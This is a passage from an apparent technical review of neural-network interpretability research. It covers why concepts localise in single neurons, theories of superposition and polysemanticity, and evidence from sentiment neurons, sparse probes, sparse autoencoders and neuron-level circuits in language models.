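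The proof then has three steps. With exactly *n* units, the readout can't ignore any part of the layer, so *h*(*s*) = *As*. Next, no entry of *A* can be negative, because an input with only one active factor would then give some unit a negative activation. Finally, Zhou and Klindt compute the energy. If *C* is the fixed variance and *E_ik* is the average over classes of the mean of factor *i* times the mean of factor *k*, the energy is

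2*C* + 2 Σ_*j* Σ_*i*<*k* *A_ji* *A_jk* *E_ik*.

No term in the sum can be negative, so the energy is lowest when every term is zero. A unit that mixes two factors has at least one positive term.

In a class where two factors each have a mean of 1, and therefore a variance of 1, storing them separately costs 4. The units 0.8*s*₁ + 0.6*s*₂ and 0.6*s*₁ + 0.8*s*₂ have the same total variance but cost 5.92. The extra cost arises because the factors add together before the activation is squared, not from a bias as in Whittington and colleagues' example.

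The energy saved by giving each factor its own unit depends on the factors being active at the same time. An exponentially distributed factor is almost never exactly zero, so every factor is present in every input. If two concepts never occurred together, *s*₁*s*₂ would always be zero, and a unit that responded to both would use no more energy than two separate ones. Many pairs of concepts in real text rarely occur together, so the energy argument for separating them is weaker than the theorem suggests.

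### Recovering factors from mixed units

Zhou and Klindt start from the factors and reach a different result. The units may remain mixed, but the individual factors can still be recovered if only a few are active at a time. The labels depend on the factors through a matrix *A**, which compresses *n* factors to *r* numbers. The theorem assumes that at most *k* factors are active in any input, that there are at least *r* units, and that *A** maps no nonzero vector with at most 2*k* active factors to zero.

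The last condition ensures that two different inputs with *k* active factors each can't look the same after compression. Their difference involves at most 2*k* factors, and *A** never turns such a difference into zero. The network's own matrix *A* loses exactly the same information as *A**. So if we remove the part of *h*(*s*) that the readout ignores, the factors are the only solution of *As* = *h*(*s*) with at most *k* active factors.

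Zhou and Klindt offer this as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders. However, the theorem shows only that someone who knows *A* can recover the factors. A sparse autoencoder must also learn the directions in *A*, without seeing the factors.

### Tests on artificial data

The first experiment used five factors, 100 classes and five units. Zhou and Klindt compared a ReLU output with a linear one, and exponential factors with factors on the surface of a sphere. A linear readout recovered the factors almost perfectly in all four cases. Without weight decay, only the combination of exponential factors and a ReLU output moved towards one factor per unit.

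One experiment tested the effect of too few units by setting *r* to 8 and varying the number of units from 2 to 10. A nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one with two, four or six units, but both were nearly perfect with eight or ten. This held for three distributions of the factors.

The sparse recovery experiment compressed 16 factors to eight numbers, with one, two or three factors active at a time. A method that used the known matrix recovered the factors almost perfectly. Ordinary linear regression explained only about half of their variance, as expected when half of the dimensions are missing. Dictionary learning, which also had to learn the directions, reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.86 with one active factor and did notably worse with more. This result is the most relevant to sparse autoencoders, and it falls short of the perfect recovery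 in the theorem.

Zhou and Klindt also broke the assumptions of the one-factor theorem one at a time. All but one of the runs in the table used a weight decay of 0.03.

| Change | Mean correlation coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Product of rates differs between classes | 0.662 |
| The same, with a bias for each class in the readout | 0.962 |
| Factors correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.968 |
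| Gamma distribution instead of exponential | 0.990 |
| Log-normal distribution instead of exponential | 0.668 |
| Sign of each factor flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Sign of each factor flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Leaky ReLU output, which allows small negative values | 0.987 |
| Linear output | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |

Several assumptions can therefore fail without much effect, but the factors need to be non-negative. If a factor is equally likely to be positive or negative in every class, its sign carries no information about the label, and a good classifier can encode only its size. That size has no correlation with the signed factor, so the score of 0.049 probably does not mean that the units were thoroughly mixed.

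The result for the linear output is hard to explain with the theory, because the units lined up with the factors even though their activations could be negative. Neither a linear output nor weight decay favours any axis, so the symmetry argument suggests that the training rule or the starting weights did. Zhou and Klindt trained with Adam, which treats each coordinate separately, but they did not test another rule.

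### Neurons that recur in other networks

Nobody knows the true factors in real networks, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction that if two networks each have a separate unit for a concept, a selective unit in one should have a close match in the other. They used an automatic interpretability score as a stand-in for selectivity, and compared it with each unit's highest correlation with any unit in the other network.

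The two measures were positively correlated in all 12 comparisons among four vision models. The pattern was weaker in three language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama), which processed the 100,000 most common words on Wikipedia one at a time.

The researchers also analysed existing recordings of 58 neurons in one macaque and 110 in another, made while the animals viewed 3,200 images. The correlation was 0.158 in one direction (*p* = 0.0986) and 0.135 in the other (*p* = 0.312). Neither is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the recordings provide little support for the prediction.

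The results for artificial networks are consistent with the theory, but they also fit other explanations. For example, a unit that responds erratically would be hard to interpret and have no close match elsewhere, whether or not the selective units had recovered true factors.

### From classifiers to generators

Zhou and Klindt's theorems are about networks that predict labels. Predicting the next word is a similar task, so the linear theorem could apply to a language model's final layer if the true probabilities have the required form.

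The one-factor theorem is a much worse fit. A transformer's final activations can be negative, and there is no reason to expect their number to equal the number of factors behind a text. Unequal word frequencies are less of a problem, because a bias for each word can absorb them. The feed-forward layers are a more natural place to look for one concept per neuron, since activation functions such as ReLU keep their activations non-negative or nearly so. However, those activations don't feed directly into the softmax.

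Image generators are even further from the theory's assumptions. The log-odds argument depends on predicting labels, which a GAN or a diffusion model need not do. The theorems of Whittington, Dorrell and their colleagues are closer because they concern reconstruction, but they assume that a single linear step follows the layer. The tree units in Bau and colleagues' church generator feed several more nonlinear layers. The standard training objectives for these generators also do not directly penalise activations. The energy argument is therefore a plausible explanation of why some concepts are localised in single units, but so far the direct tests on generative models have all used VAEs.

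### Does training find the cheapest code?

Even where a theorem applies, training may not reach the optimum in a reasonable time. In Zhou and Klindt's experiments with exponential factors and a ReLU output, a linear readout soon recovered the factors, but the units took far longer to align with them. The table shows how many of ten runs reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.90 within a million updates, and the median time those runs took to reach it.

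| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 133,500 |

These networks had only five factors to separate. Training on cross-entropy alone does little to make them separate the factors fully, because a mixed code that keeps all the information can predict the labels just as well.

Training can also concentrate a neuron's weights when the objective has no energy term. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) studies neurons whose weights are large for one continuous patch of the input and close to zero elsewhere. This differs from the localisation of concepts, because a neuron with such weights need not respond to a single concept.

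They trained a single ReLU neuron to distinguish inputs whose neighbouring values are correlated over long distances from inputs with shorter correlations. The inputs were artificial signals with some statistical properties of natural images. Early in training, the weights *w* approximately follow

(2/τ) d*w*/d*t* = φ(Σ₁*w* / √(*w*·Σ₁*w*)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)*w*,

where τ sets the speed of learning and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two kinds of input. The second term limits the size of the weights. The function φ, which acts on each coordinate separately, determines their shape. If φ grows faster than a straight line, weights in a region that is already slightly ahead grow faster than the rest, and a single peak forms.

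Whether a neuron's weights concentrate on one patch of the input depends mainly on the excess kurtosis of the individual input values, which is their kurtosis minus 3. The weights concentrate when the values are always −1 or 1, which gives the lowest possible excess kurtosis, −2. They spread across the whole input in waves when excess kurtosis is sufficiently positive. The starting weights influence where the patch is, and in 26 of 28 runs with inputs of −1 and 1, the equation predicted the exact position of the peak.

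Elliptical input distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, are an important exception. The theory predicts waves for them whatever the kurtosis. Lufkin and colleagues confirmed this for three such distributions, including one for which the kurtosis of the neuron's summed input was infinite.

The rule also held for networks of ten neurons when the second layer's weights were fixed. When the second layer was also trained, only some neurons localised, even with inputs that favour localisation. The authors attribute this to the second-layer weights, which change the effective variance of the input for each neuron.

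## Why do several concepts share one neuron?

The theories of efficient codes predict one concept per neuron under suitable conditions, but many neurons in trained networks respond to several. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that Mu and Andreas found in 2020 that some neurons in vision models respond to related concepts, others to simple logical combinations of concepts, and a substantial fraction to concepts that seem unrelated. There are three main explanations for the unrelated mixtures. A layer may have fewer neurons than concepts to represent. Two concepts may end up on the same neuron by accident while other neurons are free. Or the concepts may have directions that are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

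### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the shortage of room in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list of *n* numbers, which they call features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and tries to rebuild it:

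*h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Column *W_i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that stores feature *i*. Training minimises the average of

Σ_*i* *I_i* (*x_i* − *x*′_*i*)²,

where *I_i* is the importance of feature *i*.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ_*i* *I_i* (1 − ‖*W_i*‖²)² + Σ_*i*≠*j* *I_j* (*W_j*·*W_i*)².

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, but the second, the interference, rises when their directions overlap. In this linear version, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total, so the network keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest.

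The ReLU changes this if features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

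To see how the pentagon works, suppose that all five directions have length 1 and that only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

The ReLU removes the two negative numbers. A negative bias can remove the two values of 0.31, and longer directions can offset what the bias subtracts from the active feature. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the output is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Weaker values come out too low. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.28.

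The code fails when features occur together. If the first and third features both have a value of 1, the same network outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for the second feature, which is absent. Whether this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active in 5 per cent of inputs, 90 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one, but that share falls to 16 per cent if each feature is active in half of inputs.

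*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives an example simple enough to solve by hand. Two independent features are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the layer has a single neuron. The layer can store the first feature and always output 0 for the second, with an expected squared error of *p*. Or it can store both as *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and read them with ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). This is exact unless both features are active, when *h* is 0 and both readings are wrong, so the expected error is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.1, sharing the neuron lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

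Sharing is better in this comparison when *p* is below one half. If the first option outputs the dropped feature's average instead of 0, its error falls to *p*(1 − *p*), and sharing is better only when *p* is below one third.

In the same example, the best linear readout of either feature explains half of its variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains 89 per cent at *p* = 0.1 and approaches 100 per cent as *p* falls. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a concept is missing from a shared neuron.

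Correlations between features also influence which ones share a dimension. In the toy networks, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. If the network had too few dimensions to represent two correlated features separately, it sometimes stored only their sum.

### Clean and mixed neurons in one layer

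So far the hidden layer has no privileged axes, because rotating *W* leaves *W*ᵀ*W*, and therefore the output, unchanged. To study individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

*h* = ReLU(*Wx*) and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

They gave this network ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each level of rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

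| Probability that a feature is active | Clean neurons | Mixed neurons | Features in the mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A layer can contain both neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several. When features were active between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the three most important each had its own neuron and the next three shared two. When features were active least often, each corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough for one per feature.

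Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in their own model. Rebuilding the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer, so the trained network bypasses it whenever possible. For example, if the neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

They therefore tried a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of every feature. A network can do this with two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution. Other networks computed absolute values with neurons that several features shared, so superposition can support simple computation as well as storage. Elhage and colleagues still consider it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, where no one has a list of the features or knows how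 important or frequent each one is.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the available dimensions as a budget that the features divide among themselves. The capacity of feature *i* is

*C_i* = (*W_i*·*W_i*)² / Σ_*j* (*W_i*·*W_j*)².

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features with equal and opposite directions have a capacity of 0.5 each, and the five features in the pentagon have 0.4 each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the pentagon reaches this limit in two dimensions, since 5 × 0.4 = 2.

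Training lowers the loss by moving capacity from features where it helps less to features where it helps more. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that has between 0 and 1 dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still lower the loss by more than this amount once it has one, and it gets no capacity if even the first small increase would lower the loss by less.

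Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a network that estimates a weighted sum of squares, Σ *v_i* *x_i*², from too few squared neurons. Here *v_i* is the importance of feature *i*, and *k* is the kurtosis of the features, which are independent and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When *k* is above 3, a feature shares its dimension if

2λ/(*k* − 1) < *v_i* < λ,

where the threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. More important features get a dimension to themselves, and the network ignores less important ones.

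Suppose a network has two dimensions, the kurtosis is 5, and four features have importances of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Then λ is 0.8. The first feature gets a full dimension, the next two get half a dimension each, and the last gets none.

A feature that is usually zero and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with total probability *p* has kurtosis *k* = 1/*p*, so rarer features of this kind have higher kurtosis. At *p* = 0.05, such a feature shares dimensions with others if its importance is between about 0.11λ and λ. When *k* is 3 or less, which means these features are active at least a third of the time, sharing never helps. The network then uses its dimensions for the most important features and drops the others.

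This account fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues well, although the two groups used different tasks and activation functions. It explains why a single layer can hold both clean and mixed features. But capacity depends only on the angles and lengths of the directions, so rotating *W* does not change it. A feature can therefore have a full dimension to itself and still be spread over many neurons.

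### How many features can overlap

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study how many slightly overlapping features a layer can hold before they become impossible to tell apart. They use frame theory, the study of sets of vectors with more members than their space has dimensions. They keep the formula ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*) but restrict each feature to 0 or 1, and require only that the output is positive for exactly the features that are active.

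Colours illustrate the problem of fitting three concepts into two dimensions. If red, green and blue are placed 120 degrees apart in a plane, a dark red with one third red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If every colour uses at most two of the three components, each point stands for a single colour.

For *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap μ between any two directions satisfies

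μ ≥ √((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))).

With 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, this lower limit is 0.03. If a set of directions reaches it and *k* features are active, an inactive feature receives at most *k*μ from the active ones, while an active feature keeps at least 1 − (*k* − 1)μ. A bias can separate active from inactive features as long as (2*k* − 1)μ is less than 1, so any combination of up to 17 features can be active.

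This simple calculation assumes that all the interference adds up in the worst possible way. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove sharper results, which depend on how the active features are chosen. If recovery has to work for every combination, well-spread directions can handle on the order of √*d* active features. If the features are active at random, the number rises to the order of *d*/log *n*, because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. For *d* = 1,000 neurons and *n* = 10,000 features, these numbers are about 30 and 110, ignoring constant factors.

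The theorems show that a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons if few are active at once. With more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to several features, whichever way the axes point. The theorems take the features' directions as given and don't show that training finds good ones. They also assume that each feature is either present or absent, whereas a concept such as sentiment has degrees.

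### Collisions at the start of training

In a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and a workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and others found that neurons can mix features even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Their network otherwise resembles the first toy model, but it has no biases and is trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the activations. Exactly one feature is active in each training example.

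The starting weights are random, so each feature has a slightly larger weight on some neurons than on others. If *W_ik* is the weight between feature *i* and neuron *k*, and interference between features is negligible, training changes the size of the weight at a rate proportional to

(1 − ‖*W_i*‖²) |*W_ik*| − λ,

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. The first part is larger for larger weights, while the penalty is the same for all of them. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and the rest shrink. The threshold rises during training until each feature has only one neuron left, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

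Two features collide if they start with their largest weights on the same neuron. With *m* neurons, this has a probability of 1/*m* for any given pair, so *n* features should produce

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*m*

colliding pairs on average. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is 4,950/1,000, or about five pairs, even though nine neurons out of ten could stay empty.

Only about half of these collisions last. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also triggers the other's output. This raises the loss, and training soon moves one or both features off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the unwanted output is negative, so the ReLU removes it and training has no reason to separate the features. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about *n*²/(4*m*), or 2.5 in the example. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of mixed neurons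 closely followed this formula, which gives 64 for the narrowest layer and 4 for the widest.

Adding neurons is an inefficient way to reduce these accidental collisions. A layer with 100 neurons has enough room for 100 features, but it takes about 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number of collisions down to one.

One reader objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which two features never occur together. If both features on a neuron are active, their opposite contributions cancel and the network loses both. The reader predicted that mixed neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features sometimes occurred together. One of the researchers agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not tested how the number of mixed neurons changes with how often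 features occur together.

The penalty on absolute activations is also uncommon in modern networks. The report suggests that activation functions or normalisation might make neurons compete in a similar way, but leaves this for future work. Bereska and Gavves mention a related hypothesis from Marshall and Kirchner that the cause is noise during training, such as from dropout, which switches off units at random. In their account, the noise makes redundant copies of a feature useful, and the copies end up on neurons that also represent other features.

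### Rotated directions

Rotation can make every neuron look mixed, as in the example of head angle and skin brightness, even without a shortage of neurons or an accident. Rotating the layer back separates the concepts again. If three concepts lie along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the neurons are also mixed, but no rotation can give each concept its own neuron. Rotation is most plausible as an explanation in layers without privileged axes.

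Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition that distinguishes these cases. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and if a single decoder can recover all the features to a stated accuracy. A rotated set of perpendicular directions fails the first condition, even if its neurons look mixed. The second condition excludes directions that overlap too much for the features to be recovered.

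Accidental collisions meet this definition because the two colliding features have opposite directions and a ReLU can still recover both. They would not count as superposition under the more common definition, which requires more features than dimensions. Depending on the paper, "superposition" can therefore mean a necessary compromise or an avoidable accident.

### What a single neuron can pick out

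Mixing can also arise from where a concept's examples lie. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples, each a point in activation space. Its theory concerns the neurons of sparse autoencoders, but the geometry is the same for any neuron that applies a ReLU to a weighted sum plus a bias. Such a neuron is active only on one side of a flat boundary.

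They distinguish three levels of success:

- A neuron detects a concept if it is active for essentially all of the concept's examples. It may also be active for other things.
- It separates the concept if it is active for every example of the concept and for nothing else in the data.
- It approximates the concept if the region where it is active nearly coincides with the concept across the whole space, including places where there are no data.

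A single neuron can separate a concept only if the convex hull of the concept's examples doesn't touch the convex hull of the other data. Suppose a concept has examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other data lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The hulls are the two diagonals of a square, so they cross at the origin and no single neuron can separate the concept.

Two neurons can detect the concept together. One is active when *x* − *y* + 1 is positive, and the other when *y* − *x* + 1 is positive. Both are active for the two examples of the concept, but each is also active for a different one of the other points. Each neuron therefore looks mixed on its own, although the concept is present exactly when both are active.

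In general, a group of neurons can separate a concept in this way if the hull of its examples contains none of the other data. If we added a point at (0, 0) that does not belong to the concept, this condition would fail, and no number of such neurons could separate the concept. According to Zhang and colleagues, this limit matters especially when a group has to separate a narrow concept from the rest of its parent category, such as poodles from other dogs.

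Groups also increase the number of concepts a layer could distinguish. Five neurons form 15 different groups of one or two, so up to 15 concepts could each have their own group. But different groups may be active for the same data, and counting groups doesn't show that useful ones exist.

Approximation is harder still, because neurons with flat boundaries must together follow the concept's outline. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a smooth convex concept in *r* dimensions, *q* neurons can reduce the error at a rate of *q*^(−2/(*r*−1)). Doubling the number of neurons halves this bound in three dimensions but lowers it by only about 1.4 per cent in 101 dimensions.

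All these results concern what suitable neurons could represent, not what training produces. They also imply that a neuron is "mixed" only relative to the concepts people have named, since the examples that activate it may share a coherent pattern for which people have no word.

### Telling the causes apart

The three main explanations make different predictions about the directions of the concepts and about what happens when a researcher changes the layer.

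| | Too few neurons | Accidental collision | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles between concept directions | Some are not right angles | Colliding pairs point in opposite directions | All are right angles |
| Unused dimensions | None | Some | Possible |
| Effect of rotating the trained layer | Some neurons stay mixed | Colliding pairs stay together | Every concept can get its own neuron |
| Effect of training with more neurons | Mixing can end once there is one neuron per concept | Mixing falls slowly | No reason for mixing to end |

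If concepts share a neuron by accident, the pairs should change when the same network is trained again from different random weights. If a shortage is the cause, the pairs should be more predictable, because concepts that rarely occur together interfere least when combined. Elhage and colleagues considered using differences between networks to detect mixed neurons, but their results on correlated features suggest that the same combinations may recur.

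These tests are straightforward in toy networks, where researchers know the features. In a trained generator, they must first estimate the directions, and errors in the estimates can create or hide overlap. Testing a sample of concepts also can't show that a layer has run out of room, because untested concepts take up room too. The causes can also act together, as when a rotation spreads overlapping directions over even more neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* left open whether most mixing in real networks is necessary or accidental. In a September 2026 review of the field, Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot identify the source of mixed responses from the responses alone.

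Some indirect evidence favours overlapping directions over rotation alone. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates how similar two networks look if they store the same features through unrelated random mixtures. When features far outnumber neurons, common similarity scores are roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of features. Two networks with 1,000 neurons and the same 20,000 features would score only about 0.05. In pretrained vision and language models, sparse-autoencoder features matched across models better than the raw activations did, as overlapping directions would predict.

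Rotation alone would not produce this gap, because rotating a layer doesn't change the scores. But the gap could also appear if the autoencoders discard activity that the models don't share. The result is therefore consistent with superposition but doesn't measure how much of it there is.

A neuron in a language model that is active for both riverbanks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than to two unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that shared word forms account for part of the overlap that researchers have credited to superposition. To rule out this effect, an experimenter has to compare different meanings of the same word with meanings expressed by different words.

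## How closely do single neurons in language models match single concepts?

In 2017, researchers found a neuron in a language model that seemed to represent a concept almost alone. Many later gave up on neurons in favour of learned directions, but several groups returned to neurons in 2026.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, none of them labelled as positive or negative. The model was a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, with 4,096 units. It read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated a single vector after each byte, and predicted the next byte from that vector.

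To find out what the vector contained, they ran the network over labelled reviews and fitted linear classifiers to the final vector. On IMDB film reviews, the values of one unit formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier with all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent.

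They also had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1 throughout. The random samples they printed for 1 praised hammocks and trousers, while those for −1 were mostly complaints, sometimes with positive sentences mixed in. This is good evidence that the unit influences what the network writes, though they showed samples rather than measuring the effect.

The gap between 92.30 and 92.88 would be small even if a hundred other units carried the same information about sentiment as this one, because adding them to the classifier would not improve it. The small gap therefore does not show that almost everything the network retains about sentiment is in this one unit, which is what Radford and colleagues took it to suggest. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran a better test by removing the unit. They trained new classifiers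 on four sets of reviews and measured their accuracy in per cent.

| Units available to the classifier | Film review sentences (SST) | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | Full IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.7 percentage points. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and on the SST sentences most of these sets did better than the sentiment unit alone. The sets had the advantage of 100 times as many units, so the sentiment unit is still remarkable, but plenty of information about sentiment lies outside it. Their result does not contradict the steering experiment, because they removed the unit from the classifier's input and not from the language model.

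The unit also represents something narrower than the sentiment of a whole review. Radford and colleagues described it as a running estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to chance. A classifier that averaged the vector over the whole sentence still scored 89.13 per cent.

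When Radford and colleagues retrained their language model, a strong sentiment unit appeared again, but with the opposite sign. This is expected from the symmetry argument for privileged axes, since flipping a unit's sign can leave the network's function unchanged. Recurrent networks of this type process each unit separately, and this one was trained with Adam, which gives at least two possible reasons for a concept to align with an axis. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, sentiment in later language models lies mostly along a single direction, which need not correspond to a single neuron.

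### Probing a few neurons at a time

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The MLP reads the residual stream through one or two matrices, applies an activation function, and writes the result back through another matrix. An MLP neuron is one of the values computed between the input and output matrices.

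A sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only a few of a layer's neurons. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with the whole layer, the concept can be read from that neuron. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe gets two, four or eight neurons, the concept is spread over a group. Gurnee and others used sparse probes in 2023 to identify features that small groups of neurons represent, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Gurnee and others found families of neurons that recur in independently trained GPT-2 models.

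This fits the correlations between networks that Zhou and Klindt measured, but a neuron can recur across networks without representing a concept. Other studies reviewed by Shilov and colleagues found neurons that detect a particular token or short phrase, and neurons that regulate the confidence of predictions. These neurons have identifiable functions, but few people would call those functions concepts.

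A sparse probe can also succeed on a neuron that responds mostly to other things. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched for neurons that detect 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. The selected neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the probability that a text with the phrase activates the neuron more than a text without it. But the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase.

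Both results can hold when a phrase is rare. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text out of 100,000, and texts containing it activate a neuron more strongly than 98.8 per cent of other texts do. The AUC is then 0.988, but for every text with the phrase, about 1,200 texts without it activate the neuron more strongly.

### From neurons to dictionaries

Language models may store features in superposition, with more features than neurons, so researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for features in directions instead of single neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on residual stream activations at the model's middle layer. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and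 the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest, 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Some features responded to quite abstract concepts. One was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, including misspelt variables and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code, while a large negative value made the model respond to faulty code with the output it would have produced without the bug.

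Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the dictionary's features simply matched individual neurons. They took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and computed each feature's correlation with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it shared at most 9 per cent of the feature's variance.

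Another model, Claude 3 Opus, used examples to write an explanation of each of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. Of 50 neurons inspected separately by eye, most were active in several unrelated contexts.

These comparisons are good evidence that a typical neuron in Claude 3 Sonnet does not correspond to a single concept, but weaker evidence that neurons are the wrong units for explaining what a model does. The dictionary had a million features, so each could be more specialised than a neuron, and a feature that is easier to explain does not necessarily have more effect on the model's output.

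### Subject-verb agreement with a hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested causal importance directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in grammatical number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take "are" and "is". Their measure, *M*, is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one.

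To rank the neurons, they estimated how much each one contributes to *M*. The basic estimate for neuron *i* is

(*h_i*(*x*) − *h_i*(*x*′)) × ∂*M*/∂*h_i*,

where *x* and *x*′ are the two sentences. It multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the sensitivity of *M* to that activation. Sensitivity can vary a lot between the two activations, so a common method, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several steps between them. Arora and colleagues used ten steps.

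They obtained better results from RelP, a method that needs only one gradient calculation. RelP treats some of the model's nonlinear operations as multiplication by fixed numbers. For example, the activation function in Llama is SiLU(*g*) = *g*σ(*g*), where σ(*g*) lies between 0 and 1. RelP computes σ(*g*) for the sentence and then holds it constant. It does the same with the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step.

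Products need a correction. A Llama neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

*h* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*.

With σ held at 1 for simplicity, *g* = 2 and *u* = 3 give *h* = 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for *g* and 3 × 2 = 6 for *u*, a total of 12, which is twice *h*. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each product, so that the contributions add up to 6. These simplifications affect only the ranking, and the tests that followed used the original model.

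In those tests, Arora and colleagues kept the top-ranked neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. They computed

faithfulness = (*M*_kept − *M*_none) / (*M*_full − *M*_none),

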